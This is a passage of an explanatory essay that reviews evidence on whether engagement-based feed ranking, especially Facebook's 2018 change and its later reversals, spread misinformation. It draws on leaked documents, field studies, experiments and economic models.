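The later reversals are more informative than the launch, because Facebook changed one piece at a time and measured the result.

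Facebook's feed ranking initially gave the "angry" reaction five points, like the other emoji. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that company data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction to 1.5 points and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. Staff had considered both zero and half a point, and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

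When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. So at least one part of the engagement score had been spreading false posts with no measurable benefit to the company. The reports don't give the size of the reduction. The test also compared two versions of an engagement score, so it can't show whether a dwell score would have done better.

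Integrity demotions had not been enough to contain the problem. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

The second piece was "downstream MSI", which added the responses Facebook expected from other people along a chain of reshares to the viewer's own likely responses. A post you would probably ignore could therefore rank high for you because your friends' friends were likely to argue about it.

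Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure Facebook had adopted to make time on the site more valuable.

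Extending the change mattered because the narrower version relied on software recognising a post as civic or health-related. That software missed many posts in the countries Facebook considered most at risk of violence, according to Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated staff note. Its authors planned a month-long test in most of those countries, leaving out the United States. Three groups, each with 1% of users, would get one of three treatments:

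- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a reshare chain
- a demotion for posts at least two reshares away from the original
- no downstream MSI on any kind of post

A fourth 1% would serve as the control. None of the three treatments depends on a post's content, so they work in languages where Facebook has few fact-checkers. The authors wrote that each already had "proven effects on misinformation". But when a colleague asked about the evidence linking long reshare chains to misinformation, the cited data turned out to come only from the United States. The reply pointed to Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where demoting deep reshares had reduced inflammatory content, which is a different outcome from reducing misinformation.

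In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Cunningham and colleagues quote a fuller description of the result: "We take away all weight" based on predicted comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

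### Facebook's defence

Facebook gave several answers in 2021, some stronger than others. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before launch. The first point fairly corrects accounts that say Facebook only started ranking by engagement in 2018, but it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's own description of a major change.

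Backstrom argued that people will exploit any ranking objective and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage. This is true, and YouTube's experience with clicks supports it, but it is incomplete. The documents show that the same team proposed fixes that management declined to apply broadly.

In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook maintained that research had driven its 2018 ranking change and that ranking on one platform could not explain divisions in American society that had been growing for decades. It conceded that people were now more likely to come across a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Most of the memo is about polarisation, but the company also pointed out that misinformation circulates on WhatsApp and iMessage, which have no ranking. That doesn't tell us whether the 2018 change spread more misinformation on Facebook.

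### What outsiders measured

The best evidence in Facebook's favour is an early study, *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu, 2018), which followed 570 sites that earlier studies and lists had identified as sources of false news. Interactions with these sites on Facebook rose until just after the 2016 election, then fell by more than half by July 2018, while shares of them on Twitter kept rising. Interactions with mainstream news sites stayed roughly level on both platforms. Facebook (2018) publicised this study and two others with similar findings, and had funded none of the three.

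This makes it hard to argue that misinformation on Facebook rose sharply in the first half of 2018. It is weaker as evidence about MSI, because only the last six months of the data follow the change, and Facebook announced twelve measures against false content between the election and the study. A fixed list of sites will also miss those that appeared later.

CJR's *Fake news, clickbait still doing well after Facebook algorithm change* (2018) reports that two months after the change, NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found misinformation and clickbait still doing well alongside real news. A year later, NewsWhip's data showed divisive subjects and angry reactions near the top, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019). Lists of successful posts like these show what engagement looked like under the new ranking, but include no estimate of what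 the old ranking would have produced.

*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, by Shaw, comes closest to such an estimate. Using data that Meta supplied on how American users of different political leanings engaged with news between 2017 and 2019, Shaw computed a "reliability gap", the percentage by which unreliable articles drew more engagement than reliable ones. The gap was stable in the months before January 2018 and jumped at the time of the update. Outlets below a certain level of reliability tended to gain engagement, while those above it tended to lose engagement.

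The jump is the most direct outside evidence that the switch helped unreliable news. Shaw's explanation for it, which is more open to doubt, is homophily, the degree to which people in a network are connected to others who share their views. On this account, people share dubious stories more freely when they expect their audience to agree. Shaw estimates that each 1% increase in homophily widened the gap by 0.41%, but to get that number he has to assume that the update affected news only by changing whose posts people saw. Facebook also raised the rewards for comments and reshares at the same time, which could have favoured unreliable outlets even if homophily had not changed.

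Shaw's result is compatible with the fall in interactions that Allcott and colleagues found. Facebook was showing less news from publishers overall, so total engagement with the worst sites could fall even as engagement with unreliable outlets rose relative to engagement with reliable ones. The two studies also cover different lists of outlets, and Shaw's data extend well past July 2018. Fraxanet and colleagues, in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), suggest that the effect could build up over time, as people respond to more extreme and lower-quality posts and the ranking system learns from their responses.

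Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The political share of these posts rose sharply after the update because the number of non-political posts fell. The data cover what pages and groups published, whether or not the feed showed it to anyone, so part of the effect may be that non-political pages stopped posting.

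*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) compared Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with Italians who didn't. After Facebook's update, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, from a base of 36% across the sample. The two groups had followed the same trend before the update, and the difference appeared from the third month after it. Leaving out the months before Italy's general election in March 2018 did not weaken the result. The survey covered internet use in general, not Facebook specifically, and did not measure whether what people had read was true.

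In the United States, shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the researchers say the ranking change may have had an effect. But the shift began towards the end of 2018, nearly a year after Facebook announced the change.

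Too much changed in early 2018 for any of these studies to isolate the effect of rewarding comments and reshares. Facebook was also moving friends above publishers, favouring news outlets it considered trustworthy, promoting local news and demoting posts that begged for comments. Publishers' traffic didn't follow a simple pattern either. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% compared with the previous six months and ABC News's by 12%, but Breitbart's fell by 46%, even though a combative right-wing site should have benefited from angry comments.

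### News on Facebook since 2021

From 2021 Facebook went further and reduced the visibility of news and politics as a category. It announced the plan that February, applied it worldwide by July 2022 and tightened it in April 2023. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the result using 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations and 7.9 billion reactions to them. They used reactions as a stand-in for visibility, after checking them against view counts.

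Reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of sports leagues, shops and streaming services, rose by 78%. A general loss of interest in news or in Facebook is an unlikely explanation, because news organisations kept posting at about the same rate and traffic to a subset of their websites held fairly steady. The effect was far larger than anything that followed the 2018 update.

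Measuring from 2020–21 makes the fall look steeper. A typical news post drew about 2,400 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included a presidential election, and about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a drop of about 78%. Measured from the level before April 2020, about 1,550 reactions, the drop is about two thirds.

Across the whole period, posts from low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets, and the gap was clearest around elections. During the years of suppression, reactions to all the outlets' posts converged at a similar low level. Facebook had therefore reduced the advantage of unreliable news by reducing all news, including good reporting.

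It is unclear how much of this came from the change in objective. Removing predicted comments and shares from the scores of political posts would most hurt the outlets that had relied on comments and shares, whatever their accuracy. But Facebook was also demoting misleading posts, attaching fact-checkers' labels and limiting how many political posts could appear in a row, and the effects of these changes can't be separated using reactions alone.

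On 7 January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would stop holding back civic content and relax its moderation. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions per news post almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193, and they estimate that the turning point came between mid-November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Reactions rose for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones. The data end on 13 February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, so the increase might partly reflect a burst of interest in politics.

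Meta said in the January announcement that it would rank civic posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using explicit signals such as likes and implicit ones such as viewing a post. That July, Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in one quarter. Seven years earlier, he had described a drop in time spent of about the same size as good for the company's long-term health. The feed Meta described in June 2026 still combines engagement, viewing time and survey predictions.

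## Do people look longest at false posts, or react to them most?

In 2022, Lin and colleagues measured dwell time and engagement on the same posts. Their participants looked slightly longer at sensational posts but were more likely to like or share credible ones. But researchers studying real platforms have repeatedly found that false stories and unreliable sources get more likes and shares. These findings can both be true because the studies compare different things.

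### An experiment that measured both responses

Lin and colleagues recruited 644 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 628 finished, 145 on phones and the rest on computers. Each participant scrolled through a feed of 120 real posts. Ninety were news items, half of them false, and the other 30 were opinion pieces and tabloid trivia. The researchers asked participants to browse as they normally would and to indicate whether they would consider sharing each post. Participants could press like or share, but this did not affect what anyone else saw.

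The feed ran on Yourfeed, a research tool that Epstein and Lin describe in *Yourfeed* (2022). Many experiments on sharing show headlines one at a time in a survey, so people have to look at every one. Yourfeed puts them in a scrolling list and records how long each is in view. People share far fewer posts in this layout, with participants in a Yourfeed study sharing 7.7%, compared with 32.5% in an earlier one-at-a-time survey. People also spent longest on the post at the top of the feed and least on the one at the bottom, so it helps that the tool shuffles posts by default.

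Lin and colleagues excluded dwell times above 30 seconds or below 0.15 seconds from their analysis, along with the first and last three posts in each feed. A platform that predicts expected dwell time in seconds may keep the very long views they removed.

A separate group of 872 people rated the posts. Each rater judged 40 posts on one of eight qualities, such as how surprising, provocative or likely to be true they seemed. Many of these ratings overlap, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into fewer scores. The first score, which they called credibility, was high for posts that seemed true, informative, familiar and important. The second, which they called sensationalism, was high for posts that seemed surprising, provocative and unlikely to be true.

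They then estimated how each score related to dwell time and to the odds that a participant would like or share the post:

| Change in the post | Dwell time | Odds of a like or share |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more sensational | about 4% longer | about 20% lower |
| One standard deviation more credible | about 2% shorter | about 24% higher |

One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average post and one that scores higher than five in six posts. The percentages come from coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for sensationalism and dwell was 0.038, which means 4% longer dwell ($e^{0.038}\approx1.039$). If people like or share 10% of posts, a 20% cut in the odds lowers that to about 8%.

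Truth also mattered on its own. Posts that raters thought likely to be true got shorter dwell times, and surprising posts got longer ones.

Participants still spent about 36% longer on posts they liked or shared, even after the researchers subtracted the time it takes to press the button. Sensational posts that held someone's attention also got more engagement than those that didn't, and Lin and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop in a feed ranked by engagement. But their coefficients imply that extra attention only reduced sensational posts' disadvantage in getting likes and shares. A post one standard deviation more sensational had 20% lower odds of a like or share at an average dwell time, and 15% lower odds when the participant dwelled one standard deviation longer. The disadvantage would disappear only at about 3.6 standard deviations above the average dwell time,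 which is very rare.

The same interaction weakens the dwell result for silent readers, whom dwell signals are supposed to represent. An increase of one standard deviation in sensationalism was associated with about 6% more viewing time on posts that participants liked or shared, but only 1.4% more on posts they took no action on.

### How much 4% is worth

*Discovering why people believe disinformation about healthcare* cites a Facebook finding that people spend an average of 1.7 seconds on a post on a phone and 2.5 seconds on a computer. Four per cent of 2.5 seconds is a tenth of a second, and that much expected dwell adds 0.0004 points to a post's score at the weight X published in August 2026. If a typical post has a 4% chance of a like, a 20% cut in the odds lowers its score by about 0.004 points, ten times as much. A formula like X's would therefore rank this kind of sensational post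 lower, if people liked posts on X as they did in the experiment.

In the earlier three-post example, viewers spent 14 seconds on the startling false headline and 6 on the accurate report. Individual posts can differ that much, but the experiment found no general difference close to that size. A feed ranked by dwell alone would slightly favour sensational posts and would not penalise them for their lack of likes. But sensationalism would explain only about 3% of the variation in posts' average dwell times (the correlation was 0.17), so other features would mostly determine the order.

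The experiment did not vary the ranking, so it can't show how ranking a feed by either signal would affect the spread of false posts. The credibility and sensationalism scores are also imperfect measures of truth. Raters' own willingness to share a post counts towards its credibility score, which makes it less surprising that credible posts got more shares. But it also counts towards the sensationalism score, and sensational posts still got fewer likes and shares.

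No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Epstein and Lin suggested a useful follow-up in which each participant would see posts in one of three orders: random, ranked by other participants' shares, or ranked by other participants' dwell times.

Other experiments support the finding about engagement. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants were willing to share 7% of false news items and 11% of true ones, and they clicked through to 7% of false items and 9% of true ones. However, they had just judged each item's accuracy and knew the right answer before they could click. According to *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024), Chen, Pennycook and Rand found in earlier experiments that a headline's perceived accuracy affected sharing more than how evocative or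 familiar it was. The finding about dwell still depends on one experiment.

### False stories on Twitter

Twitter data appear to show the opposite. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They searched for replies that linked to a fact-check, found the tweet each reply was answering, and traced its chain of retweets, which they call a cascade. Their data cover about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, involving some 3 million people.

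False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after the researchers accounted for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers, so well-connected accounts don't explain the gap. Bots sped up true and false claims about equally, so they don't explain it either.

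Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty is part of the answer. False claims differed more than true claims did from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Surprise was associated with longer looks in the Yourfeed experiment and with retweets on Twitter.

Ranking can't be the main cause of this pattern, because Twitter's home feed was in time order for most of the period. Twitter only began personalising it in 2016, near the end.

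The sample is unusual, though, because it includes a true claim only if fact-checkers had investigated it and someone had replied to a tweet about it with a link to their verdict. Most accurate news meets neither condition. The researchers tried to address this by having three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But they found those cascades with rumour-detection software, so the second comparison was also between false rumours and true rumours, not ordinary news.

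The paper's most striking claim is that false cascades went deeper, passing through more steps from person to person. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compares true and false cascades of the same size in the same data. It concludes that true and false news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in "infectiousness", meaning how readily each share leads to another. Larger cascades tend to be deeper, so more infectious false news would produce deeper cascades without taking a special route through the network.

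A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in size. In the simplest model, each share leads to $R$ further shares on average, and a cascade's expected size is

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}\qquad(R<1)$$

With $R=0.80$, the expected cascade size is 5. Raising $R$ by 10%, to 0.88, increases the expected size by two thirds, to 8.3. Large differences in cascade size are therefore compatible with small differences in how individual people respond.

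The depth figures are also less certain than the size figures. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a post to whom, and their errors grow with the size of the cascade.

*From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024), which covers X during a health crisis, found that people kept posting links to false news items for 61 days on average, compared with two days for true ones. False items also drew far more posts in total, but a story that circulates for two months can collect more posts than one that circulates for two days even if each person who sees it is no more likely to post it.

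### A sixfold gap on Facebook

During the 2020 US election, Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook*, collected 7.5 million posts by 2,551 American news pages. Posts from pages with a reputation for misinformation got an average of 4,670 reactions, comments and shares, about six times the 765 for other pages.

However, most of the misinformation pages had more followers than their counterparts. On the far left, the median misinformation page had 1.1 million followers, compared with 248,000 for other pages. When the researchers divided each page's total engagement over the five months by its number of followers, the median was lower for misinformation pages, at 1.46 interactions per follower against 2.06 for the rest. The mean was higher for misinformation pages, at 3.71 against 3.15, because a few of them had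 extremely high engagement per follower.

Engagement per follower is also flawed, because a page can raise it by posting more often. I would most trust the comparison among far-right pages, where misinformation pages and other pages both had a median of about 200,000 followers. Among these, the median post from a misinformation page got 561 interactions, 81% more than the 310 for the median post from other pages.

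Facebook's data did not include how many people had seen each post, so Edelson and colleagues could not tell whether viewers were more likely to act on misinformation or whether more people saw it. They tried using video views, which Facebook counted after three seconds of watching. This failed because 246 videos had more reactions than views. Each person can react only once, so some people must have reacted without watching for even three seconds.

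### Anger and sharing without reading

Outrage is one plausible reason for the extra engagement. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed over a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–21. On Facebook, links to misinformation sources drew more "angry" reactions than links to trustworthy sources. On Twitter, the odds that replies contained outrage were 86% higher on average for misinformation sources. The odds were still 57% higher when the researchers compared links posted by the same users.

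Links that drew more anger also got more shares, whether or not the source was trustworthy. On Facebook the association was slightly stronger for misinformation, while on Twitter it was stronger for misinformation in two datasets and for trustworthy news in the third. Outrage therefore seems to help accurate news spread too. Misinformation gains more overall because it provokes outrage more often.

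Anger also predicted sharing an article without opening it, slightly more strongly for misinformation. Other emotional reactions had similar effects. People who share an article without opening it can give it a high engagement score while spending very little time on it.

McLoughlin and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 730 people saw 20 headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Participants were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and about equally willing to share true and false ones. Sensational posts got fewer shares in the Yourfeed study, but its sensationalism score combines provocation with surprise and implausibility, so the two studies measured different qualities. If provocation encourages sharing and implausibility discourages it, posts with high sensationalism scores can get fewer shares even though outrage on its own goes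 with more.

### The same person's posts on seven platforms

Different pages or posters may have different audiences, which makes their engagement hard to compare. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, avoid much of this problem by comparing each person's posts with that person's other posts. If someone with 500 followers usually gets ten likes, they check whether that person's links to poor sources get more than ten. They collected nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, across X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated the sites by combining six sets of expert ratings, and counted likes and reshares but not replies.

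A person's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same person's posts linking to the highest-quality sites. Lower-quality links got more engagement on all seven platforms, including left-leaning ones. The effect of political lean varied by platform, with conservative news doing better on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones.

The association was particularly strong on Mastodon, and the messaging app Telegram had a similar pattern. Mastodon shows posts in time order, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused the association there. Some of it must come from what people choose to like and reshare.

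The gap came more from low engagement with well-known high-quality sources, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from high engagement with low-quality ones, so it does not show that people prefer low-quality sources. Paywalls did not explain it. People also posted far more links to high-quality sites, which got more engagement in total.

The study left out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok because comparable data on individual users was not available. Qummar, Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2026) have since found that engagement on Instagram also favours outlets with lower-quality reporting, but they compared publishers, so differences between the publishers' audiences may explain part of this result.

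### Why both sets of findings can hold

The field results differ enormously in size, and the gap is smallest where the comparison is closest:

| Comparison | Advantage of false or unreliable posts |
|---|---|
| Average post, all Facebook news pages, 2020–21 | about 6 times the engagement |
| Median post, far-right Facebook pages, 2020–21 | 81% more engagement |
| Fact-checked claims on Twitter, 2006–17, accounting for the poster's characteristics | 70% more likely to be retweeted |
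| Posts by the same person, seven platforms, 2024 | 7% more engagement |

These studies cover different years and platforms and define bad information differently, so the differences between the rows have several causes. Still, the pattern is consistent with much of the raw gap coming from who posts unreliable news and who follows those accounts.

The Yourfeed experiment removed that factor by showing randomly chosen posts to people who had not chosen to follow the sources. Suppose 10,000 people include 1,000 fans of a conspiracy page, who share its stories 10% of the time, while everyone else shares them about 1% of the time. A random sample of the 10,000 would share a false story from the page about 2% of the time. If they would share an accurate story from an ordinary outlet 4% of the time, the accurate story would be shared more often in the experiment. On a platform, though, the page's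 story goes first to its 1,000 fans and gets 100 shares, while the accurate story, shown to 1,000 ordinary followers, gets 40.

Sharing in the experiment also had no social purpose, because Yourfeed's posts had no authors and its participants had no friends watching. McLoughlin and colleagues argue that people share outrageous stories partly to show loyalty to a group or take a moral stand. The instruction to consider sharing each post may also have made people more careful. Lin and colleagues note that what people say they would share correlates with what gets shared on Twitter, but a pretend share may not involve all the same motives as a real one.

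Publishers can also create a gap that has nothing to do with readers' tastes. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, model a site that watches how its last story did before choosing the next. After a true story, the chance that the next one is true is $\alpha+\gamma k$, where $k$ is the share of readers who engaged. After a false story, it is $\beta+\theta k$. In the long run, the fraction of the site's stories that are false is

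$$v_f=\frac{(1-\alpha)-\gamma v_{tc}-\theta v_{fc}}{1-\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $v_{tc}$ is the fraction of stories that are true and that a typical reader engages with, and $v_{fc}$ is the fraction that are false and that a typical reader engages with. The relation holds whatever readers prefer.

Suppose a site always shows a reader a false story after one that gets engagement and a true story after one that doesn't. Then $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=\theta=-1$, and the formula reduces to $v_f=v_{tc}+v_{fc}$, so the fraction of stories that are false equals the overall rate of engagement. Now suppose the reader can't tell true from false, and engages with 60% of stories one week and 20% the next. If the site publishes 100 stories each week, about 60 are false in the first week and 20 in the second. Of those 80 false stories, 40 get engagement, or 50%. Of the 120 true stories, 40 get engagement,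 or 33%. False stories appear more popular only because the site publishes more of them when the reader is already more engaged.

To test the idea, Stewart and colleagues took 25 recent stories from each of 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream sites, and had 1,000 Americans rate the headlines for accuracy. Less plausible stories got more Facebook engagement on misinformation sites, while the reverse was true on mainstream sites, though both correlations were weak (about −0.11 and 0.13). A sample of fact-checked claims, many of them from misinformation sites, could therefore show false claims getting more engagement than true ones even when a broader mix of news does not.

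Stewart and colleagues also surveyed 119 Twitter users who had previously shared links to misinformation sites. These users, too, said they would rather click on and share headlines they thought accurate. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the sites' strategies, not their readers' preferences, drive engagement with false stories. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because they did not observe how any site chose its stories, and their evidence about preferences comes from the same kind of hypothetical question as the Yourfeed experiment. Their model supports a more modest claim well, that engagement counts can mislead us about what readers want.

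A ranking system only has to predict readers' actions, not what they want in this deeper sense, so the most relevant field evidence is engagement relative to views. Mosleh and colleagues had view counts only for X, where a person's links to low-quality sites got slightly more views and more engagement than their other links. The association with views was only a fifth as strong as the association with engagement. Extra views therefore don't fully explain the extra engagement, and people who saw the low-quality links were probably more likely to act on them. That would give these links a small advantage under a score that counts likes and reshares. None of these field studies recorded dwell time, so there is no equivalent figure for a score based on it.

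## How could a scoring rule favour misinformation?

A scoring rule could increase the small advantage that links to unreliable sites seem to have in likes and shares, or it could give false posts an advantage even when people don't value them. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly as mathematical models, and none requires a company to want misinformation to spread.

### Reading impulse as preference

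*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a platform is like a party host who sees only that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps. The host cannot tell whether the guest wants more, or ate without thinking and hopes nobody refills the bowl.

Their model describes someone going through a feed one item at a time. With probability $p$, an item appeals to impulse, and the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise they make a deliberate choice. For a while, each item is worth $\bar v$ to them on average, and after each one there is a probability $q$ that they would still benefit from another. Once that interest runs out, further items are worth nothing. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. On average, this gives

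$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{net value}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the term with $q$ covers the items the person wanted, and the term with $p$ covers those they saw only because impulse kept them scrolling. Take $W=1$ and $\bar v=2$:

| Content | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($q=0.8$, $p=0$) | 5 | 5 |
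| Interest lasts longer ($q=0.89$, $p=0$) | 9 | 9 |
| Stronger pull on impulse ($q=0.8$, $p=0.8$) | 9 | 1 |

A session of nine items can thus leave the user much better off or hardly better off, and a company that records only session length can't tell which. If the company keeps raising $p$, sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches five sixths, when a visit lasts ten items and has no net value. Beyond that point the user is better off staying away, so usage, which had been climbing steadily, stops.

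Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful in the model, because items that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raised $\bar v$ from 2 to 2.4, the user's net value would rise from 5 to 6. But if the company then chose the setting that produced the longest sessions, the user's net value would again be zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the mistake comes entirely from treating behaviour as a measure of preference.

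The model does not represent whether posts are true or false, so it applies to misinformation only if false posts appeal more to impulse than to considered judgement. This may happen when angry people share articles they haven't opened.

Ranking by dwell time has the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues use "engagement" to mean session length, so their model is already about time. The problem may even be worse for dwell time than for likes, because someone who stops at a lurid headline can still decide not to like the post, but the time they spent looking at it still counts. The Yourfeed results for sensational posts are consistent with this, though the extra looking time was small.

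The model should be applied with caution, because it counts items in a session, not seconds per item, and because pressing "like" can be as thoughtless as looking. Someone who flicks through 200 clips has a long session and a short dwell time on each clip, while someone who reads one difficult article has a short session and a long dwell time. The model therefore gives a stronger reason to avoid setting total time as a company goal than to avoid adding a dwell term to a scoring formula.

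### How rank feeds on itself

A post near the top of a feed gets more responses partly because of where it is. If the ranking system treats those responses as evidence of appeal, the post stays near the top and collects more.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a post's position with 585 American Reddit users. They captured r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, and made versions of each capture in which the same ten posts rotated through the ten positions. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about, and repeated the task with two more sets of posts.

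Moving a post from the top to positions 6 to 10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%. If 20% of people would choose a post at the top, about 13% would choose it in those lower positions. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced them.

In an experiment that used still screenshots of ten posts, a post's position had no significant effect on how relevant, misleading or well made people thought it was. A higher rank may therefore bring a false post more readers without making it more believable. The experiment probably understates how much rank affects readership in a real feed, where many people never scroll as far as the tenth post.

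The feedback loop enlarges any early lead, including one that a post got by luck. It doesn't favour false posts as such. Platforms can weaken the loop by adjusting for a post's position in the feed, as LinkedIn's long-dwell threshold does.

Most feeds also display how many people have liked or shared a post, which gives popular posts another way to become more popular. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) randomised both the order of ten political news articles and the numbers of likes and shares displayed with them. Among the 204 people who saw these numbers, the top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most displayed likes got 21%, and the one with the fewest got 7.2%.

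The researchers had exaggerated the differences between the numbers to make them easier to notice, which may have increased the effect. Showing or hiding the numbers made no significant difference in the Reddit experiment, perhaps because every post on a trending feed is already popular.

Neither experiment recorded whether the posts were true. *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) used an online game called Fakey, which shows players a feed with equal numbers of articles from mainstream and low-credibility sources. Each article has a randomly generated count of likes and shares. Players earn points for liking or sharing mainstream articles and for choosing to fact-check low-credibility ones.

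About 8,600 people played the game over 19 months. They liked or shared low-credibility articles more often when the displayed engagement count was higher (a correlation of 0.97), and fact-checked them less often (−0.97). The correlations were weaker for mainstream articles, at 0.66 and −0.62. Avram and colleagues calculated these figures from averages within a few broad bands of engagement, so they show that the trend was consistent but not how large it was.

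*How many others have shared this?* (2022), by Epstein, Lin, Pennycook and Rand, reached a more favourable conclusion. People were more likely to share posts with higher counts, but displaying counts at all increased the sharing of true news relative to false news. Avram and colleagues compared high counts with low ones, while Epstein and his co-authors compared feeds with and without counts. Displaying counts could therefore help true posts overall while a high count still helps any false post that has one. Displaying counts also made it harder to predict how popular a post would become, as we would expect if posts that happen to get early shares then attract more.

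### Models of a platform that maximises engagement

Economists have asked what a company would do if it understood all this and cared only about activity. In Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), *A Model of Online Misinformation*, people receive an article one after another and decide whether to share it. Each person in the model starts with an ideological leaning and enjoys positive reactions, but doesn't want to be called out for spreading misinformation.

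Acemoglu and colleagues' main result is that homophily limits how widely an article circulates, but also creates like-minded groups in which people face less discipline for sharing unreliable articles. They show that a company that maximises engagement will tend to design its algorithm to create such groups. Its incentive to amplify misinformation is strongest when articles are unreliable and divisive and people are already polarised.

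The company in this model controls whose shares reach whom, but it doesn't set weights for likes or dwell time. The model therefore explains why a company might gain from filter bubbles, but it doesn't identify a scoring formula that would produce them.

Germano and colleagues, whose Italian survey linked Facebook's 2018 change to more extreme views, have a model in which the company does choose a weight for likes and shares. The truth is a point on a line, and people's views and the news items are spread around it in bell curves. People can tell which side an item is on before they click, mostly choose their own side, and click more on items near the top. After clicking, some like or share the item if it is close to their own view, and people with more extreme views are more likely to do so. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$, the weight the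 company chooses. Popularity determines rank.

In the long run, the clicks on items at a point $y$ on the line are roughly proportional to

$$\bigl(1+\eta\,\mu_H(y)\bigr)\,f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is the supply of items at that point and $\mu_H(y)$ is how readily such items attract likes and shares. Suppose that this readiness is 0.05 for an item near the truth and 0.10 for an extreme one. With $\eta=1$, the extreme item gets about 5% more clicks (1.10 against 1.05). With $\eta=100$, it gets 83% more (11 against 6).

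A higher weight $\eta$ therefore moves clicks away from the truth. In simulations, the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on rose from 2.4 to 3.6 units as $\eta$ increased from 0 to 100. Total activity also rose, so a company that cared only about activity would choose a very high weight. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing each like or share to make a lower weight more attractive.

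The result depends on people at the extremes liking and sharing more than others. If everyone is equally likely to like and share, the result reverses. Most people in this model are near the truth, so a higher $\eta$ concentrates clicks near the truth, and misinformation falls while activity still rises. Germano and colleagues support their assumption with data on over 10 million American Facebook users, whose shares of political news clustered at the two extremes, unlike their shares of sport and entertainment.

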